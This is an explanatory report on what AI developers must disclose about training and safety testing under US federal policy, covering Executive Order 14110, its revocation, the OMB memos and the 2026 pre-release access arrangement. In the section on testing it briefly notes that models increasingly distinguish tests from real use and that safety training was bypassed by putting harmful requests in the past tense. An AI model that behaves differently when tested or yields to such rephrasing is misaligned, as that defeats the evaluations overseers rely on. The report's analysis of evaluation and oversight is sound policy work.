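# What AI developers must disclose about training and testing their models, and what the revocation of the 2023 US executive order changed

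## What there is to disclose, and to whom

AI disclosure rules specify what developers must tell others about how they built a model and how it performed in safety tests. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a US federal rule of this kind for only the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Several US states and the European Union have their own rules, and much of what the public knows comes from information that companies chose to publish. Most of these rules concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though each law defines that group differently.

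### How developers make and test a model

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from translating a letter to writing software. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts its training material well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages. Developers first gather text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which developers make usable through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. They repeat post-training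 and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

Some of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. Others are red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a model behave dangerously or reveal dangerous abilities. A developer may run the same test twice, once on the version customers will get and once on a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to. The results can mislead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and researchers have bypassed safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Readers can therefore learn little from a score without knowing how the testers obtained it.

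By the time of release, the developer knows a great deal about its model that outsiders do not. Training details cover how the company made the model: where the data came from and under what licences, what the filters removed, how many parameters the model has, how much computing power and which training methods the company used, and how it guarded the weights against theft. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that many companies withhold even a model's size and architecture. Evaluation details cover what the company learned by testing: which tests were run, who ran them, on which version of the model, and with what results, including unpublished ones.

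A company can disclose details of a model's training but not its evaluation, or the reverse. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books needs training details, and safety scores won't help her. A public health official worried about pathogens wants evaluation details first. But the two kinds of detail can overlap. If the training data included benchmark questions, a high score may reflect memorization, and only someone who knows the data can tell. Filtering the training data can also keep a model from learning about biological threats, so training details are sometimes safety evidence too.

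Developers also use unreleased models internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as more capable than publicly available models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups the missing information about them into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. If a disclosure duty begins only when a model is released, it doesn't require developers to share any of this information while the model remains internal.

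### Four recipients

A company that says it has "disclosed" its safety testing may have told the public or only a government body. Public disclosure means publishing for anyone to read, usually in a system card or a safety framework. A system card is released with a model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. Confidential reporting means giving information to a government body that does not publish it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes between the two and adds a third audience, the downstream firms that build products on another company's model.

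Recipients differ in what they are told and what they can do with it. The public can compare companies and catch contradictions, but companies will leave out whatever might help a rival or an attacker. Officials can read the sensitive parts, but the public then can't tell whether they read them carefully or acted on them. A business customer, such as a firm building a medical chatbot, needs to know where the model fails and under what conditions the developer tested it. The customer may get more information than the public does, under a contract that forbids sharing it.

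Unlike other recipients, evaluators receive a model to test as well as information to read. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluator access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only put questions to the model and study its answers. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. Time is often the most limited of the three. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

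The 2023 order required developers to report the results of their own tests to the government, which is confidential reporting. Commentators often blur these routes by saying it mandated independent evaluation.

### What makes an evaluation independent

Testing or review is independent when a body the developer does not control carries it out and can report what it finds. People also use the term "independent" more loosely, so it helps to ask in each case who chose the tests, who paid for them, and who may publish the results.

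*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard. Evaluators should be free of undue influence from the developer and from whoever supplies the computers and model access, and they should be able to repeat the tests and keep the work going over time. One of the paper's cases is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, whose researchers took part in an international evaluation exercise in 2025 but did not control it. They built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. The resulting report credits them as co-authors, but no published record shows them running a model.

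An in-house safety team fails on all three questions. The company picks the tests, pays the salaries and decides what goes into the system card. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, as saying in a talk that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The in-house team may still produce the best evidence, since it can see the data, the weights and the logs. But an outside reader cannot tell whether the team was thorough or its managers cut the work short to meet a launch date, a pressure that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes.

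A paid contractor under a confidentiality agreement is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. OpenAI describes some of its outside teams as applying their own methods, so a contractor can have real influence over the tests. It offers every assessor compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, and no payment depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though the contractor will naturally still want to be hired again. The contractor must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models and the contractor's own work product. One excerpt exempts research publications based on a model version already on general release. The contractor therefore needs approval to publish a finding made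 before launch, when it could still change the launch.

An evaluator that takes no payment from developers may still not be free to publish what it finds. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free usage, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. METR had an informal understanding that they were checking only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". METR has also tested models from the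 Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. An evaluator working that way needs no developer's approval to publish, but it sees only what any member of the public can get. As long as further access depends on the developer's consent, evaluators will tend to give up some freedom to publish in order to get it.

Government institutes are more independent of developers in funding and control. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded and do not work for the companies whose models they test. Brundage and colleagues credit their testing with finding safety problems that companies fixed before release. Where no law requires access, though, developers still decide whether the institutes can test their models. Government evaluators rarely report publicly, and their public reports are limited, though the UK institute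 discloses the most. An institute that tests a model without publishing anything may serve its government well, but the public learns about as much as it would from confidential reporting.

The question about publication is probably the most important of the three, and it is also the easiest to overlook. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. An outside assessor can do all of this without publishing anything.

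### Measuring a model by its training compute

Lawmakers need some way of saying which models a duty covers, and the commonest is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A widely used rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Tokens count each time the model processes them, so a dataset read twice counts twice.

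Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens, at roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, operations. That is just over the 10^26 threshold in US rules and about ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Another way to estimate the figure is from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. The model above would need about 540,000 chip-weeks, or 54,000 chips for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed. An operation of that size is hard to hide and expensive to run, which is part of the measure's appeal. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally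 that computing power is easier to detect and count than data or algorithms. A developer can also estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

The threshold is a rough measure for models close to it. Trained on 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the same model would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the US rules, though nobody would expect it to be noticeably safer. Whether it falls outside also depends on what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent more computation. In the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, it added about 14 per cent, which would be enough to put this model back over the threshold. The argument that fine-tuning is small has also weakened since 2024 because, as Brundage and colleagues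 observe, reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, now matters more relative to pre-training. Training totals also leave out the extra computing power that developers can apply to improve a model's answers while it is in use. Heim and Koessler themselves defend the threshold only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

### Five kinds of gap

The complaint that AI companies "don't have to tell us anything" can refer to several different failures, and they call for different repairs.

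1. No duty exists. The developer may still publish, and may have promised to, but a voluntary commitment is a promise that no law obliges it to make and that may carry no penalty if broken.
2. The duty misses some developers or models. A compute line can miss a small model whose makers trained it on the outputs of a much stronger one, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 such examples.
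3. The duty asks for too little. A company that must "describe its testing" can comply with a paragraph that omits the version tested, the name of the tester and the runs that went badly.
4. Nobody checks the answer. Heim and Koessler point out that the firms renting out the chips could confirm a compute figure without exposing the developer's secrets. It is harder to think of a similar witness for a claim about what the training data contained.
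5. Nobody enforces the duty. The law may set no penalty, or leave enforcement to an office without the staff or the inclination to pursue it.

A single disclosure rule can close one gap and leave others open. Lowering a compute threshold brings in more developers but does not prevent false answers, and a heavy fine for late filing does not improve a form with the wrong questions. The 2023 order created a new federal duty to disclose, but only for models above its compute threshold, and the test results the government was to receive came from the developers' own testing.

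## The 2023 executive order and its revocation

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. It can't create new duties for private companies on its own, but it can tell officials to use powers that Congress has already given them, and the next president can withdraw it with a signature. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consisted mostly of such instructions, on subjects from workers' rights to the government's own software purchases. Section 4.2, which takes up about a page, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring AI developers to report on their models.

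### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, learned from broad data mostly without human labelling, and worked in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the public version had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

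Clause (A) of section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" a covered model, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. Because this included planned activities, officials would hear about a model before it existed. The wording was probably broad enough for officials to ask about data and methods too. But security was the only training detail it named, and a company could plausibly have answered with just a timetable of training runs and a security plan. Such a report would not have told a novelist whether the developer had copied her books, even if she had been able to read it.

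Clause (B) covered who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how the company protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for instance when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's servers. The concern is theft, since anyone with a copy can run the model and train away its safeguards.

Clause (C) covered testing. Companies had to report how any finished model had performed in "relevant AI red-team testing", along with the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives, such as fixes made after a bad result. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, companies had to include the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on four subjects:

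- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and building ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation, meaning a model's ability to copy or spread itself

This interim list is narrower than the order's definition of a dangerous model, which also covers chemical and nuclear weapons and deception.

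Section 4.2(b) left Commerce to decide exactly which models were covered. Until it did, the section covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold reflects a worry that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology.

Section 4.2(a)(ii) separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At that speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Using Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100 chip, reaching that speed would take about 320,000 chips. The two duties together gave officials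 a rough cross-check, because they could question a company that reported a cluster of that size but no large training runs.

Commerce's power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president act to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The Act includes a broad power to gather information by regulation or subpoena, inspect a company's premises and take sworn testimony. Commerce explained how it interpreted that power in a proposed rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau reasoned that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can supply advanced models, whether those models are reliable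 and hard to sabotage, and what an enemy could do with them.

That reasoning is easy to accept for questions about how many companies can build such models. It is harder to accept for questions about whether a chatbot could help an amateur grow a pathogen, though the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. No court seems to have ruled on this.

The choice of statute also determined who could read the companies' reports. Section 705 of the Act forbids officials to publish information collected this way unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. Everything reported under section 4.2(a), including red-team results, was therefore confidential, and officials could not release it on their own authority.

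### Whether the order required independent evaluation

Section 4.2 of the order did not require developers to test their models or to let outside testers in. The order defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers", which a developer's own staff could carry out. Other sections mentioned outside evaluators, but they assigned tasks to officials, not developers. The Department of Energy, for example, was to consult outside evaluators as appropriate while building its own testing tools. The order's opening principles called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" before AI systems go into use, but these principles were addressed to federal agencies and did not bind companies.

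A developer that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and run no red-team tests on it would still have had to tell Commerce about the training under clause (A) and the weights under clause (B). Under clause (C), it could have reported that it had no results without breaking any rule. The interim wording makes this fairly clear, since it covers "any red-team testing that the company has conducted".

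Even once NIST finished its guidance, the order probably would not have required developers to test their models. The main wording of clause (C) refers to testing based on that guidance and so seems to assume that testing happens, but a duty to report results is different from a duty to produce them. If the drafters had wanted to compel tests, they could have done so in a sentence.

A developer's report that it had done no tests would still have been useful to the government, because officials could have asked why. But the clause also created a slightly perverse incentive, because a company could avoid having alarming results to report by not testing. This probably mattered little for the largest developers, which were already testing their models and publishing some of the results. It would have mattered more for a newcomer with a large computing cluster and a small safety team.

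Another gap in the interim wording is that it covered only tests the company had "conducted." If university researchers had found on their own that the model gave usable help with a pathogen, the company could have left that finding out. A test by a paid contractor is less clear, though a company that commissions a test has arguably conducted it.

The words "independent evaluation" appear more than twenty pages later in the order, in section 10.1(b)(viii)(E). That section required the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write guidance for agencies on their own use of AI. The guidance was to include recommendations on several topics, one of them "independent evaluation of vendors' claims concerning both the effectiveness and risk mitigation" of their products. The phrase therefore refers to how agencies might check vendors' claims, and it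 was not relevant to developers that sold nothing to the government.

OMB then set a requirement rather than a recommendation, but only for agencies. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, gave them until 1 December 2024 to comply with a paragraph headed "Independently evaluate the AI", which applied to AI that affects people's safety or rights.

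An agency that wanted to use a vendor's model to help decide benefit claims had to write an impact assessment and test the model in realistic conditions. If the vendor would not share the model, the agency could query it and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get results back. The agency's chief AI officer, an oversight board or another suitable office also had to review the paperwork and confirm that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. No one directly involved in developing the system could serve as a reviewer.

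This review was a real but limited check. When an agency bought software, the reviewer was outside the vendor's control but worked for an organisation that might badly want the software. When the agency built the system itself, the reviewer and the developer had the same employer. The memo required the reviewer at least to read documents, but it did not require a new test at that stage. An agency could also get an extension of up to a year, or its chief AI officer could waive a requirement.

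M-24-10 also required agencies to document where a model's training data came from. An agency that could not get the data had to obtain a sufficient description of it from the vendor. Vendors had no legal duty to provide one, but they had an incentive to do so if they wanted to make the sale.

### What officials had done by January 2025

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau later called this survey a pilot. The number of companies surveyed and their answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies provided detailed test results.

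The survey was a single request, and the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". In September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed the rule that appeared in the Federal Register. It would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company tells the bureau whether it is carrying out, or plans within six months to carry out, a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or whether it has or plans to acquire a cluster above the size limit.
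2. If so, the bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. It has seven days to reply to requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

A developer planning to start a large run in September 2025 would have had to tell the bureau by 15 April and would probably have answered its questions before the run began, which would have been unusually early. The order's interim threshold had left some doubt about whether it covered planned models, because it referred to a model that "was trained" above a certain level. The proposal removed that doubt.

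The proposal also settled some questions about how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute. It included fine-tuning as well as pre-training in its definition of training, a broader view than Heim and Koessler took. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the definition did not make clear whether pre-training and later fine-tuning are one run or two. A model that ends pre-training just under the threshold and crosses it during fine-tuning would be covered only if the two stages count as one run.

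The bureau's questions would also have gone beyond the order. The proposal lists a fourth topic, other information about safety, reliability or national security risks, and attributes it to section 4.2(a)(i), which has only three clauses. This topic would have let officials ask a developer with no red-team results what it had done instead. The proposal still gave outsiders no part in the testing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called for wider participation in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, including a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties to report directly to the government.

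In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients of civil and criminal penalties for breaking the proposed rule and said it expected a final rule within months.

Voluntary outside testing of models began in this period. After the order, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. They still came closer to independent evaluation than anything the order required of developers. The belief that the order mandated independent evaluation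 may come from confusing these agreements with the reporting duty and the memo on agencies' own AI.

It is harder to establish whether any model crossed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". This is good evidence about released models, but it relies on an April 2024 survey of large models, "virtually all" allows for exceptions, and models still in training are excluded. The bureau also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, but that estimate covers computing clusters as well as models, so it does not settle the question either.

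xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, and outside analysts generally put its training compute above 10^26. Most of that training must have taken place while the order stood. The likeliest answer, then, is that no model on public release had clearly crossed the line before 20 January 2025, but that at least one unreleased model had. The duty lapsed at about the moment it was starting to apply to real models.

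### The revocation and what survived it

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Section 2 lists 78 revoked actions, including some on climate policy, student programmes and lines of succession in government departments. The 2023 order is the 59th, item (ggg). *Executive Order 14148* gives no specific reason for revoking it.

Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order, as a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* confirms. Some law-firm pages give the wrong number for the revoking order. The mistake is understandable because three days later the president signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which is entirely about AI and, according to its opening section, "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The 2023 order had already been revoked by then, and section 5 of the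 new order refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

Revoking the 2023 order did not address the actions that agencies had already taken under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Executive Order 14148 had started a general review of those actions. Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, ordered a specific review by the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. If they found that an action stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance", the responsible agency was to suspend, revise or rescind it, as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until then. The order also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI.

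| Element | Outcome | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's instruction to collect reports on training, weights and red-team results | Ended | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce's instruction to collect reports on large computing clusters | Ended | Revoked on the same day |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Never finished | Still a proposal when the order fell |
| Agencies' independent review of the AI they use | Continued under another name | M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 |
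| Checks on AI vendors' claims | Continued under another name | Advice to agencies in M-25-21 |
| AI Safety Institute | Continued under another name | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

Work on the proposed rule seems to have stopped. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. Commerce appears to have published neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal since. The revocation did not itself end the proposal, which rested on the 2023 order but also on the Defense Production Act and an older order that delegates the Act's powers to Commerce, both of which remained in force. Commerce could perhaps have proceeded under those two authorities, but the new administration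 had told agencies to remove such measures.

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 but kept several of its rules for agencies. The new memo merges the old categories of safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI into one, called "high-impact". Agencies must still test these systems before use and write an impact assessment, and someone within the agency who was not involved in development must still review it, but the reviewer now has a smaller role. Under M-24-10, the review had to establish that the system worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks, and it was part of the process for approving the system. Under M-25-21, the reviewer identifies concerns or gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must see those comments before signing but can go ahead despite them.

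M-25-21 largely kept M-24-10's certification and publication requirements for waivers. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, as far as the law allows, and their chief AI officers must recertify each waiver every year. M-25-21 also advises agencies to test what vendors sell them and to check that a vendor has not trained its model on the test questions. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) makes the change sound more dramatic than it is in the text. It describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who had previously overseen "layers of bureaucracy", but agencies must still conduct internal reviews.

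The AI Safety Institute stayed within NIST, but Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a brief that emphasises national security, standards and the assessment of foreign models. This fits what the Congressional Research Service describes as an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. CAISI still evaluates models, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on its work to estimate that leading Chinese systems trail the strongest closed American ones by about three to eight months. No law had required developers to cooperate with the institute, so the revocation removed no legal right of access. It did remove the background pressure to cooperate that came from the government also collecting mandatory reports.

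### Whether revoking it was a mistake

The administration argued in its order of 23 January that existing policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The complaint about social agendas plainly refers to other parts of the 2023 order, which included a principle on equity and civil rights. It has little bearing on whether a company should tell the government how it protects its model weights.

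The bureau's own estimates weaken the complaint that section 4.2 held back innovation. It estimated that the proposed rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year from all new respondents combined. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. Government agencies tend to underestimate paperwork, and these answers would have needed lawyers and senior engineers. But even ten times as much work would be a minor expense for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

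A better case for revocation concerns the risks the reporting might have created. The bureau's questions had to cover certain topics but "may not be limited to" them, so a company could not know in advance what it would have 30 days to answer. The government would also have collected details about the country's most valuable models and how their owners protected them. The bureau itself called this information "extremely sensitive", and the Congressional Research Service has warned that a similar collection under a later federal scheme could attract attackers. Finally, if a president can use a law about defence supplies to question companies about chatbot safety, the limits of that power are not obvious, and someone who supports disclosure might still prefer Congress to set them.

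The case for keeping the order begins with information the government could not easily get any other way. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the proposed rule would help officials "keep pace with new developments in AI technology". This modest claim was probably correct. Companies with the most to hide can decline to take part in a voluntary arrangement, and the January 2024 survey shows that a mandatory request was practical. The government also still needed this information after the order was revoked. In June 2026, under Executive Order 14409, the administration that revoked the 2023 order asked developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models before release.

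The reporting duty seems to have imposed little burden and had a real but limited benefit, and most of the reasons given for scrapping it did not concern the duty itself. The objection to open-ended questions was fair, but Commerce could have addressed it by narrowing the final rule.

The federal government lost the most information when the order was revoked. It would have had early notice of large training runs and regular reports on security and red-team results. The bureau expected the number of reporting companies to rise as the technology advanced, so the loss has probably grown since 2025. The public lost very little, because it was never going to see the reports, and the order gave customers, journalists and university researchers no right to read system cards or test results. Independent evaluators lost no access, because the order had not given them any.

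Developers would have reported on their own tests, and neither the order nor the proposed rule set up a routine for the government to check those reports. The Defense Production Act would have allowed inspections and sworn testimony, but section 4.2 did not direct anyone to use those powers.

The order was also fragile from the start, because the statute behind it, the Defense Production Act, lets a president collect this kind of information but does not require him to. The reporting duty would therefore last only as long as a president wanted the reports. A final rule would have lasted a little longer, because an agency must usually go through a public process to repeal one. But the January 23 order directed agencies to grant exemptions while they worked on repeals, so a finished rule might have become ineffective within weeks.

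The rules for agencies' own use of AI had a firmer legal basis. M-25-21 cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 as a basis for requiring agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, and cites a separate statute for requiring annual inventories of their AI uses. A president can rewrite the guidance under those laws but cannot repeal them. Congress has never passed an equivalent law for companies that build AI models, and according to Prabhakar and colleagues, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026.

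## What the federal government asks of developers now

No general federal law requires a developer to report how it trained a model or how the model performed in safety tests. Since June 2026 the Trump administration has instead asked developers to let officials examine some models before release, an arrangement it calls voluntary. No statute or regulation obliges a company to take part, but it is less clear that a company can safely refuse, because ten days after ordering the arrangement the government used a different power that drove two models off the market.

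### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (full text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, the process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Most of the order concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3, which concerns developers, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for examining the models that do well on it.

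The order calls those models "covered frontier models" but does not define the term. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must score to qualify.

A test of ability can catch a distilled model that is good at hacking but falls below a compute threshold. But a developer cannot work out for itself whether a classified threshold applies. Under the 2023 order, it could estimate its training compute and compare it with the 10^26 threshold. Now it has to ask the government, and if it doesn't, it may never learn whether the threshold applies to its model.

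The order lets developers do three things under the framework:

1. While a model is still in development, the developer can ask officials whether it qualifies.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

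The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before public release, though people often describe the period as running up to public release. A developer planning to give partners a model on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and might not release it to the public until November. Thirty days is a maximum, so two days of access would also satisfy the order. A full month would be long for outside testing, which has sometimes lasted less than a week.

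Under the order, the government asks developers for access to a model but not for training details. The order does not mention documents or specify whether officials would only query the model or also examine its weights. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results. The order gives officials no right to answers, so companies would respond under whatever terms they had agreed to.

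The test also covers only hacking, whereas the 2023 order's interim list of subjects also included biological weapons and self-replication. A model that gave an amateur real help with a pathogen but wrote mediocre code would probably fall below the new threshold, and officials would have no reason under this framework to examine it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could still test it, but only if the developer agreed. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The new order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear what resources the testers will have.

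The administration bases its claim that the system is voluntary on Section 3(c), which provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasised this clause in its summary and described the government's access as an "early look".

Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Section 5 also says that no one has a right to enforce the order in court. A developer that believed officials were running a licensing system therefore could not sue them for breaching section 3(c), although it might be able to challenge a particular action under another law.

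### The June export-control order and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the publicly available version of Mythos 5). The suspension covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces part of the company's statement. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

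Commerce relied on export controls, the laws that restrict transfers of sensitive goods and technology abroad. These laws can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, which explains the directive's reach. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports, the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not quickly establish each customer's nationality.

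The fullest chronology comes from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government and later sued for records of the new system. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

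The directive did not require Anthropic to disclose anything, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the government had found a serious danger, misread a test result or acted for some other reason. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration's handling of AI, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate.

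While the controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, Axios reported on 25 June in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, described a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve customers one at a time during the preview.

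OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It had also told the government which partners were taking part. This was a form of confidential reporting, and OpenAI and the officials decided between themselves what it included. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Cybersecurity Dive quoted OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer networks. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

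### The framework the government has not published

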